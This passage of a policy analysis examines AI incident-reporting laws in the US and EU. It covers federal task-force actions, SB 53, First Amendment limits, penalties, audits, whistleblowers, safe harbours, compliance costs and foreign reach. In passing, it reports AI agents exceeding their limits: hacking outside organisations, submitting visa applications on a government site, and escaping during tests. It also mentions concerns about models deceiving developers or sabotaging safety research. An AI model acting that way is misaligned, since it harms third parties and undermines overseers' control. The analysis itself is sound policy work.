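This record supports compelling a short list of facts by a fixed deadline. Under a voluntary scheme, the company decides when to report and whether to report at all. An open company is also at a disadvantage, since its name appears in the headlines while a quieter competitor's does not. Defenders of voluntary reporting can fairly argue that the companies wrote better reports than any statute required, and that a mandatory form may encourage lawyers to supply the minimum. The existing mandatory rules also performed poorly, because their definitions did not cover the events. The longer analysis can stay voluntary for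 minor events and go to an investigator for serious ones.

### The federal government's changes of approach

The US government moved from a pledge to a demand to an offer of leniency in about six weeks. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. President Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that no court can enforce it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, with compulsory membership and rules approved by a federal agency. Without those two features, the AI version would be another voluntary scheme.

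In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications on a live government site, a new White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers that disclosing and fixing incidents was a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays the Axios report of this statement and notes that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The force's leaders then warned that delay and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

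The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. It discussed no new laws or rules. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official and a vice chair of the force, took on the job of building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

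Accounts of the offer of leniency differ on whom it would cover and on whether the task force recommended it or discussed it as an option. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the site of a company that sells AI software tools, reports that the task force advised agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. It attributes this to an administration official. The Reuters account, carried in The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), confirms a meeting on 12 November. It reports that Michael described progress on national reporting standards for AI developers, and that the group discussed options for letting critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, come forward "without fear of legal consequences".

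Reuters mentions neither a 12-month period nor protection for AI developers. Emergent also says the meeting was on a Thursday but dates it 14 November, a Saturday. The government may well have given the 12-month advice, but a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on it until an agency publishes the terms.

Even if the advice is exactly as Emergent describes it, a developer has reason to be careful about what it tells the Super Intelligence Force, because one of the force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is investigating two of the companies that signed the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic. It subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

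Advice to federal agencies also can't bind state officials or private plaintiffs. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking. A developer reading that letter could reasonably conclude that it might lose the right to run more tests if it describes a failed one.

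The administration had also said it would not protect companies from liability in general. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). An October article, Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. A promise of fewer regulatory penalties is compatible with this policy, because an injured company could still sue. But together the two messages give a developer little idea of the legal consequences of filing a report.

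### Legal powers to require reports

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so the October demand has no obvious legal basis. The government could use general powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, the basis for the 2024 survey of developers. The act lets the president require reports and inspect records needed to carry it out. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a large developer, so the main deterrent is the possibility of prosecution. However, the act focuses on defence supply, and most of its provisions lapse unless Congress renews them.

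The FTC can order named companies to file special reports about their business, even when it does not suspect wrongdoing. It used this power in January 2024 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI investments and partnerships. Such orders would be a quick way to collect one round of answers on incidents or internal use. They are less suitable for a permanent system with 72-hour deadlines, because the agency has to write and issue them to particular companies.

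States can require reports under their general authority to protect health and safety, subject to the Constitution and any federal law that overrides theirs. A new federal statute written for AI would be the firmest legal basis. It could set deadlines, penalties and the permitted uses of a report together, which none of the powers taken from other laws does.

A corporation cannot use the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination to refuse to file, because only individuals have that privilege. The engineer who signs the report may be able to claim it, however. A rule can reduce this problem by making the company responsible for the report and not requiring employees to swear to their own conduct.

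### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and it protects companies too. The leading case in favour of disclosure rules is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to mention that clients might owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. To compel other kinds of speech, a state usually has to show that it drew the law narrowly to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices, including one about state-funded services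 such as abortion.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, are closer to AI reporting. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a law that made social media companies report to the state how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court thought the law was probably unconstitutional because it compelled companies to take positions on contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. It rejected California's argument that the First Amendment did not apply because the assessments were confidential.

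A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is the same kind of document, an opinion on a disputed subject written only because the state demanded it. Supporters of reporting rules can reply, fairly convincingly, that the two California laws concerned the risks of other people's speech, whereas the danger that an AI agent will break into a computer is more like the danger that a machine will injure someone. Governments routinely require makers of drugs, cars and aircraft to report dangers of that kind. SB 53 also lets each company set its own risk thresholds, so the state does not dictate what the company must believe.

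The reply is weaker when the danger comes from what a model writes, such as instructions for making a weapon, because a developer can argue that the text is speech. No court appears to have ruled on SB 53 on this ground, so the outcome is uncertain. A requirement to report the times, systems and actions involved in an incident should be much easier to defend than a requirement to give an open-ended opinion about the future.

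In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that every charity soliciting donations in the state file the names of its largest donors with the attorney general. It did so mainly because the state collected the names from every charity but rarely used them to investigate fraud. The charities that sued had also found nearly 2,000 confidential forms on the attorney general's public website. A government that doesn't read the sensitive reports it collects, or fails to protect them, therefore weakens its legal case for requiring them.

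Drafters can prepare for a legal challenge by putting facts and judgements in separate sections and stating that each section stays in force if a court strikes down the other. On the specimen form for Heron 2, the factual section would contain the dates, compute, number of copies of the weights and test scores, and the judgement section would contain a statement about the overall likelihood of catastrophe.

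### Penalties and enforcement so far

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

California's legislature cut its maximum fine from $10 million during negotiations over the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the fine depends on the severity of the violation and applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. The analysis lists no fine for smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish release reports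 and report incidents. A drafter who copies the California model should decide whether to leave that gap.

The difference between the American and European maximum penalties grows with a company's revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million, and for one with $20 billion it is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million for both, which is 0.005% of the larger developer's revenue.

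Suppose the larger company expects that admitting a breach would cost it $50 million in lost contracts. If it stays silent and is found out, it loses the $50 million and pays the fine. With a $1 million fine, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 98% (50/51). With a $600 million fine, silence is cheaper only if the chance is below about 8% (50/650). Real companies also care about their reputation and about obeying the law, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. But the calculation suggests that California's fine will do little to deter a company from hiding something expensive to admit, though it can still deter careless paperwork.

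The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. Midas argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

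OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have become public since.

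Whichever reading is right, the dispute shows that rules companies write for themselves are hard to enforce when they are vague. Legislators could require a company to publish any clarification of its commitments before releasing a model, and instruct courts to read ambiguous commitments against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. This would encourage clearer frameworks, though some companies would probably respond by promising less.

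Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By October its AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, after judging the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a blog post on the original Euronews report).

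The Commission is known to have requested information from the companies, though Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. There is no public sign of a fine. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to answer such a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. OpenAI's answers therefore carry legal risk, though its original notice may have been voluntary. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing, so a company could challenge the request.

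### Catching false and missing reports

Raising the chance of discovery can deter concealment as much as raising the fine. In the example above, a company facing California's maximum fine would still gain by hiding a breach even if it expected a 90% chance that officials would find it, so California would need to raise both. An office has four main ways to find what a company has left out of its reports: audits, whistleblowers, preserved records and its own tests.

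California and New York have no equivalent of Illinois's yearly audits, because legislators dropped audit requirements from earlier versions of the bills. An auditor with access to staff and logs can check whether a company's reports match what happened, including whether it recorded an incident without reporting it. The main objections are the cost, the small number of qualified auditors and the lack of agreed standards. Without such standards, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework but may have little basis for judging whether the framework was any good.

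Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The effect may be smaller for AI, because measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI company's safeguards. The design is still worth copying, with companies paying into a fund and the reporting office assigning the auditors.

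**Whistleblowers.** Employees often know about an incident before any official could. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about company activities that the employee has reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

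The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill, although they do much of the testing and data work for AI companies. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, someone who suffers retaliation can sue only for injunctions and legal fees. That would do little for an employee who loses a well-paid job and valuable shares.

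The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. A single SB 53 fine cannot exceed $1 million, so California would need a different formula. Compensation for lost pay and protection for contractors are probably more urgent than rewards.

**Preserved records.** The letter from the attorneys general lists 11 categories of material that investigators want after an incident, including how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, its internal reviews, earlier unauthorised access by its models, and staff complaints about safeguards. The attorneys general warn that a court could penalise OpenAI for destroying such material if a lawsuit followed. A ban on deleting records once a company suspects an incident should cover staff warnings as well as technical logs, because logs can show what an agent did but not whether managers had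 ignored the danger.

**Government testing.** Officials can repeat some of the tests a company reports and compare the results. They don't need to repeat them all. If each model has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, a company that falsifies its results for five models has a 67% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8^5). A different score would justify further questions, though it would not prove dishonesty.

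Testing needs staff and independence. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its new powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A White House that wants to help or punish a particular company could pressure the testers. A statute could protect them by fixing the director's term and requiring the centre to publish its testing methods and a summary of results.

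### Limiting a safe harbour

A safe harbour gives up some punishment in exchange for information. If it is too generous, a company can behave recklessly and avoid punishment by reporting what it did, but lawyers will advise staff to put as little as possible in writing if the protection is too narrow.

American aviation has a tested way to protect people who promptly report ordinary mistakes without shielding deliberate or repeat offenders. A pilot who reports an unsafe event to NASA's confidential programme can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The pilot must also have filed the report within ten days and have no violation on record from the previous five years. Even then, the regulator can still find that the pilot broke the rules.

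The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally bars litigants from using a company's incident report as evidence in court, and stops regulators from basing enforcement on information they obtained solely through a report. The underlying logs and emails remain available to a court. Protecting only the report suits AI well, because a plaintiff can still prove what happened but cannot use the company's early and possibly mistaken account against it.

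A safe harbour for AI incidents could combine these two approaches. It would protect a company from regulatory fines over the reported event if the company met the deadline, kept its records and fixed the fault. It would not cover knowing or reckless conduct, a false report, or another incident with a cause the company had already reported but failed to fix. It would not affect victims' claims.

Suppose one of Larkfield AI's agents enters a supplier's server through a software flaw that nobody knew about. Larkfield reports this within 72 hours, so the regulator can't fine it for the breach, but the supplier can still sue, using the server logs as evidence. Now suppose an engineer had warned managers twice that the test network was open to the internet, and they ran the test anyway. Larkfield would lose its protection from the fine, because the managers knew about the risk and ignored it.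 The regulator should have to prove this with emails, logs or witnesses, not with the report alone.

Any exclusion for recklessness leaves companies uncertain, since a regulator can call almost any known weakness reckless afterwards. A statute can reduce this uncertainty by listing examples of recklessness, such as switching off monitoring without a replacement or repeating a test after a warning without any new safeguard. Removing the exclusion would be worse, because the companies with the most to hide would gain the most from reporting.

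GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, and the reported 12-month federal policy would be roughly such a pilot. The government could measure its success by the time between detection and notice and by the share of incidents that outsiders found first, but it would need figures from before the pilot for comparison. The number of reports is a poor measure because it would probably rise anyway as companies ran more agents.

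The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about digital threats, expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to The Express Tribune. Renewal would help developers share details of a hacking technique their agents had used. It would help less with an incident such as the visa applications, which involved no cyberattack.

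### Keeping the filings secure

A reporting office would hold accounts of how models escaped, which safeguards failed and what unreleased models can do. Spies, criminals and competitors would want this material, and hackers have broken into American regulators' systems before. In 2016 they broke into the securities regulator's filing system and obtained company announcements before publication, which allowed traders to profit from them. In January 2024 intruders reached a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans, though the agency found no evidence that they copied anything.

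SB 53 requires California's emergency office to take "all necessary precautions" to protect internal-use reports. This duty is reasonable, but the office still needs a plan for meeting it. It would need encrypted storage separate from its ordinary network, physical security keys for every user, and a record of who opened each file. It should not accept reports by ordinary email. Staff would need background checks and a waiting period before they could join a company whose filings they had read, although this would make it harder to recruit people with the right skills.

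The easiest way to protect the reports is to collect less information. An office has no reason to hold model weights, full training code or working attack instructions, and it could inspect the most dangerous test results at the company's premises and record only its conclusions. It could delete technical details after a fixed period unless an investigation was under way. Deletion would leave later investigators with fewer old cases to compare, so the office should keep a short summary of each case with its causes and dates.

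Each agency that receives a copy of a report is another place it can leak from. A statute can require recipients to meet the same security standard and forbid them to use a protected report for another purpose. It can also require the office to tell a company promptly if someone has stolen its filing. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a government that discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential may owe the owner compensation. The reporting form should therefore list the exceptions to its promise of confidentiality, including any transfer to prosecutors, so that companies see them before submitting anything.

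## Estimating the effects on developers

Published estimates of what a reporting rule costs developers mostly cover staff time, which is the easiest cost to estimate and probably the smallest. A report can also expose a company to fines and lawsuits or help a competitor, and the company may have to delay a release until the report is ready.

### The cost of preparing reports

The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its proposed quarterly survey would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, according to the Federal Register. It gave no breakdown by task and no cost in dollars. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2025) divides the hours among 15 companies, the most the department expected to cover, and gets 333 each, or about two months' work for one person. If the rule had covered only five companies, each would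 have needed 1,000 hours.

Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that its figure was much too low. Rinehart also cites the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. At $150 an hour, that implies at least 3,800 hours, more than ten times the official average. Neither the executive's estimate nor the official one deserves much trust, because the executive's company does not train large models and, as Rinehart notes, agencies often base such estimates on an analyst's personal judgement.

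Neither California nor New York appears to have published an official estimate of what its law costs developers. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. This is weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of anyone doing the work. The estimates are also for the June 2025 bill, which required regular outside audits that the final act does not.

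The most detailed estimate for Europe comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it estimates €362,500 for five extra staff to run tests for three months, about €101,000 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total is about €1.4 million, but only 0.07% of the much larger investment.

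The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, estimated costs for a parliamentary draft that was more demanding than the final act, so its euro figures may well be too high. Its percentages are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of chips that a company can reuse for later models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. The same €1.4 million is about 1.5% of that cost, roughly twenty times the published share.

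Some estimates for the AI Act are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one of up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate is from 2021, before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of reporting on those models.

To see how the burden varies with size, we can use the top of the chatbots' range for New York, which is 2,810 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that would cost about $420,000.

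| Developer | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large and established | $20 billion in annual revenue | 0.002% |
| Just over the US revenue line | $500 million in annual revenue | 0.08% |
| Just over a 10^26 compute line | $100 million training run | 0.4% |
| Just over a 10^25 compute line | $10 million training run | 4% |

The $10 million estimate assumes that training costs rise in proportion to compute. Even a company just over California's current thresholds would hardly notice $420,000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. But a small company could reasonably object to spending 4% of a training budget on reporting. A legislature that lowers its compute threshold to 10^25 should therefore keep the form for small developers short.

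### Fines, secrets and delay

The cost of legal exposure depends heavily on the jurisdiction. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, a 1% chance of the maximum EU fine has an expected cost of $6 million, about 14 times the cost of preparing the reports. For California's maximum fine for one violation, the same chance has an expected cost of $10,000. Private lawsuits could cost far more than either, but nobody has a good basis for estimating them. Reports can also lead to new restrictions. In *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown expected the department to use companies' answers when deciding whether to impose further licensing controls.

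The value of lost secrets is even harder to estimate, and there appears to be no public case of a competitor profiting from a report filed under these laws. The loss depends on which facts a company has to disclose and to whom, so a single dollar figure would hide how much it varies. For models that companies use internally, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) separately weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing information about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and considers how to reduce the risks in each case.

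Delay could be the largest cost. If a new model would add $2 billion a year to a company's revenue, each week of delay would postpone about $38 million in sales. If Google had held back a model like that for the three weeks it took to publish the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, it would have postponed about $115 million in sales, more than 270 times the $420,000 reporting cost. The loss in profit would be smaller, since some customers would buy later.

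Current American laws don't require a company to wait after filing a release report, so it can avoid a delay by writing the report while it tests the model. But testing takes longer than writing the report, and The Future Society assumed more than five months of extra internal evaluation for a model trained with 10^26 operations. A company that did all of this evaluation after the model was otherwise ready would lose a large part of the model's commercial life. Drafters should worry more about any step that delays a finished model's release than about the number of fields on a form.

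### Keeping models small and testing less

Nobody has shown that a developer has kept a model just below a compute threshold to avoid a reporting rule, although critics predict that developers will. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26 operations, but the company attributes this to efficient training and has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of them. The incentive is also weak, because a developer that cut a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 operations would give up a tenth of the compute it had thought worth buying, mainly to avoid the paperwork of reporting.

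If developers did keep models just below the threshold for heavier duties, it would be hard to detect, because companies rarely publish their compute figures. A government with a reporting threshold of 10^25 could look for a cluster of models just below 10^26, where those duties begin, but outsiders currently can't.

A second prediction is that companies will test less, since they can't report a danger they haven't measured. SB 53 leaves some room for this, because the summaries it requires cover only assessments a developer has made. But a large developer would have to change its published framework before it could lawfully stop testing, and outsiders could notice the change.

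The evidence so far is only about whether developers publish their risk assessments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI of a breach in February. The group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. Even if the allegation is right, OpenAI may have done the assessments and kept them private.

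Testing was also patchy before SB 53 took effect. A 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism, according to CSIS. Little reported testing in 2026 would therefore not show that the law had discouraged it.

### Vaguer safety frameworks

There is more evidence on whether companies weaken their written commitments. They have a motive to do so because, according to the law firm Freshfields, a large developer can face civil penalties for breaking its own framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of them. Of the 306 commitments in the older versions that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies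 also added 173 commitments.

Some changes removed a number that an outsider could have checked. One Google DeepMind threshold previously gave the example of AI research accelerating to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its capability levels.

Weakening was already common before the new laws. Zhu found that 78% of the changes in revisions before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 were weakenings, compared with 72% afterwards. This small fall is, if anything, evidence against the prediction, but there are too few revisions to be sure. The overall share also depends heavily on Anthropic's revisions, falling from 75% to about 67% without them. The cut-off date is imperfect too, because a company could have weakened its framework after the governor signed the bill in September 2025 but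 before the law took effect.

Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. In those checks, agreement was fairly good on the direction of change but lower on whether a company had fully or only partly announced it.

That second question matters because SB 53 requires companies to explain material changes. Company announcements failed to identify 64% of the changes under Zhu's strict test and 30% under a looser test, which accepts a general reference to the type of commitment. The rate under the strict test was 60% before SB 53 took effect and 67% after. A legislature could address this by requiring companies to provide a marked-up copy showing every edit, along with a list of the commitments that became weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but it did not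 publish one for the largest.

A related California law also suggests that companies will give only general answers if a statute lets them. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI and Google posted brief, vague statements, and that Google used one statement for all its generative AI services. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law, so the statute's wording did allow a useful answer.

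### Internal models and safer practice

Developers keep powerful models for internal use, but there is no evidence that reporting rules are the reason. The employees who spoke to Axios were worried about safety, and a release report costs little compared with the revenue from a leading model. A law would be more likely to discourage release if it attached expensive audits or large fines to release and required almost nothing before it. Requiring developers to report on internal use removes most of the incentive to withhold a model.

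Supporters hope that companies will take more care if they know someone will read their reports, but there is little evidence for this. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. This shows that a company may change its practice after an embarrassing public incident. But SB 53 did not require the disclosure, so the pause is not evidence that the law changes companies' behavior, and OpenAI might have paused even if nobody outside the company had known.

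Public transparency was declining before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much AI companies disclose, gave an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall may come from the indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition. A 2026 edition, which does not appear to be available yet, would help show whether companies publish more, but a higher score would not prove that their models are safer.

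The EU's Code of Practice offers no clean comparison either. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so signatories faced no risk of a fine in the first year. In Zhu's data, Meta, which refused to sign, strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened in its 2026 revision and added 57. Anthropic, which signed, weakened 56 and strengthened four in version 3.0 of its framework. The Code's supporters would have hoped for a different pattern, but two companies are too few to support a conclusion about the Code in general.

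In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the free-market Reason Foundation worries that the quarterly summaries on internal use will become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. A drafter could let companies confirm in one line that nothing has changed, as the Commerce proposal did. The time saved would be better spent on officials' questions about reports that contain something new, since companies are unlikely to improve their safety if officials never respond to what they file.

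### Who supported which law

OpenAI's position has changed the most. It opposed SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until he signed it, according to The Next Web. It then backed the New York and Illinois acts, although they have stronger requirements. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed a narrow test for incidents, covering conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

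OpenAI stood to gain from its proposal. It wants compatible state laws to develop into a national standard, which would save it from following many different rules. Asking for a stronger law also made it look responsible just after it had suffered the breach that exposed the gap in California's law. Neither motive makes the proposal wrong. A company with first-hand experience of a danger may know more about it than the legislature, and officials can judge the wording on its merits.

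Anthropic supported SB 53 and had published its own proposal for a transparency law limited to the largest developers and systems. CSIS compared nine frameworks and was surprised that only Anthropic's left out security measures, such as protection for model weights. A law like the one Anthropic proposed would mostly have required what the company already did, while making less open competitors do the same. Companies that voluntarily publish their safety work have an obvious interest in ending the advantage competitors gain by not publishing theirs.

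Trade groups were more hostile to SB 53. In July 2025 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee wanted yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require any. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Large developers therefore gained from this opposition even when they did not lead it.

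Small companies have differing interests. Those that train their own models may fear crossing a threshold, while those that build products on a larger company's model may want more disclosure, because if the developer documents nothing, they have to find the model's faults themselves. The Future Society noted in 2023 that European start-ups and small businesses were among those who objected to exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act.

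Developers that publish their models' weights have fewer secrets to lose through reporting than other developers do, since anyone with the files can work out the model's architecture and size, though not how the developer trained it. Their legal exposure may last longer because they can't repair or withdraw copies that other people hold. They also can't see most misuse, so a duty to report incidents should depend on what the developer knows or could reasonably discover. There is no good evidence yet that reporting rules have reduced the number of open-weight releases.

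Some investors have strongly opposed these laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 and later funded Leading the Future, a political group that targeted Alex Bores, the author of New York's act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also funded the group, although OpenAI came to support the act. Andreessen Horowitz has said it wants to protect start-ups, but it also owns shares in large developers such as OpenAI and xAI. Its stated concern and its financial interest both favour lighter rules, so its opposition is weak evidence of which size of company the rules would hurt more.

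### Whether reporting rules protect the largest firms

If small and established developers both have to comply, reporting rules could in principle protect the established ones from competition, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. In The Future Society's figures, the relative burden on a model trained with 10^24 operations is about 19 times the burden on one trained with 10^26.

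Most small companies don't have to report under the American state laws because they fall below the compute threshold. A company that crosses it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations on Epoch AI's list in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. Epoch's estimates are uncertain, but companies that can afford a training run of that size are not typical start-ups, and the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than the cost of reporting does.

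The exemptions may help smaller companies a little. These companies can sell a model without the paperwork their larger competitors must complete, and they can copy good practices from published frameworks. A company that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on the heavier duties, but these cost less than a tenth of a percent of revenue, which is too little to justify turning away customers to stay below the threshold.

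The claim is stronger in the EU, where the compute threshold is lower and there is no revenue test. According to interface, a European think tank, the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to between five and 15 providers at any time. These could include a fairly small company. The EU's maximum fine is never below €15 million, so a provider with €100 million in turnover could be fined 15% of it. Regulators would probably not fine a small firm that much for a minor mistake, but its investors and insurers have to consider the possibility.

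Compliance is also easier for companies that helped to shape the rules. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones resembling existing industry practice. An established developer can adapt a framework it already has, while a new one has to hire people to write one. Governments can reduce this advantage cheaply by publishing a standard form and a model framework, giving newly covered companies a few months to prepare, and capping fines for small developers as a share of revenue. They should still require all covered companies to report serious incidents from the first day, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

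## Applying the rule to foreign providers

Few countries have a developer above the compute thresholds, so most governments' reporting rules would apply mainly to foreign companies. A law can bind a foreign company only if the company has some connection to the country, such as offering its model, having users or training there. The law can also require the company to appoint a local representative.

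### How a law reaches a company abroad

The EU's main test is whether a provider places a general-purpose model on the EU market. If it does, the AI Act applies, wherever the provider has its headquarters. Under the Commission's guidelines, placing a model on the market includes posting its weights for download as well as selling access to it.

This works well for a company with European customers, because it can't escape the law without giving up those sales. It works less well when a company uses a model only internally or says it never offered the model in Europe. The guidelines cover the second case. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and another company builds the model into a product it sells there anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider. That company must then file the reports, even though it doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

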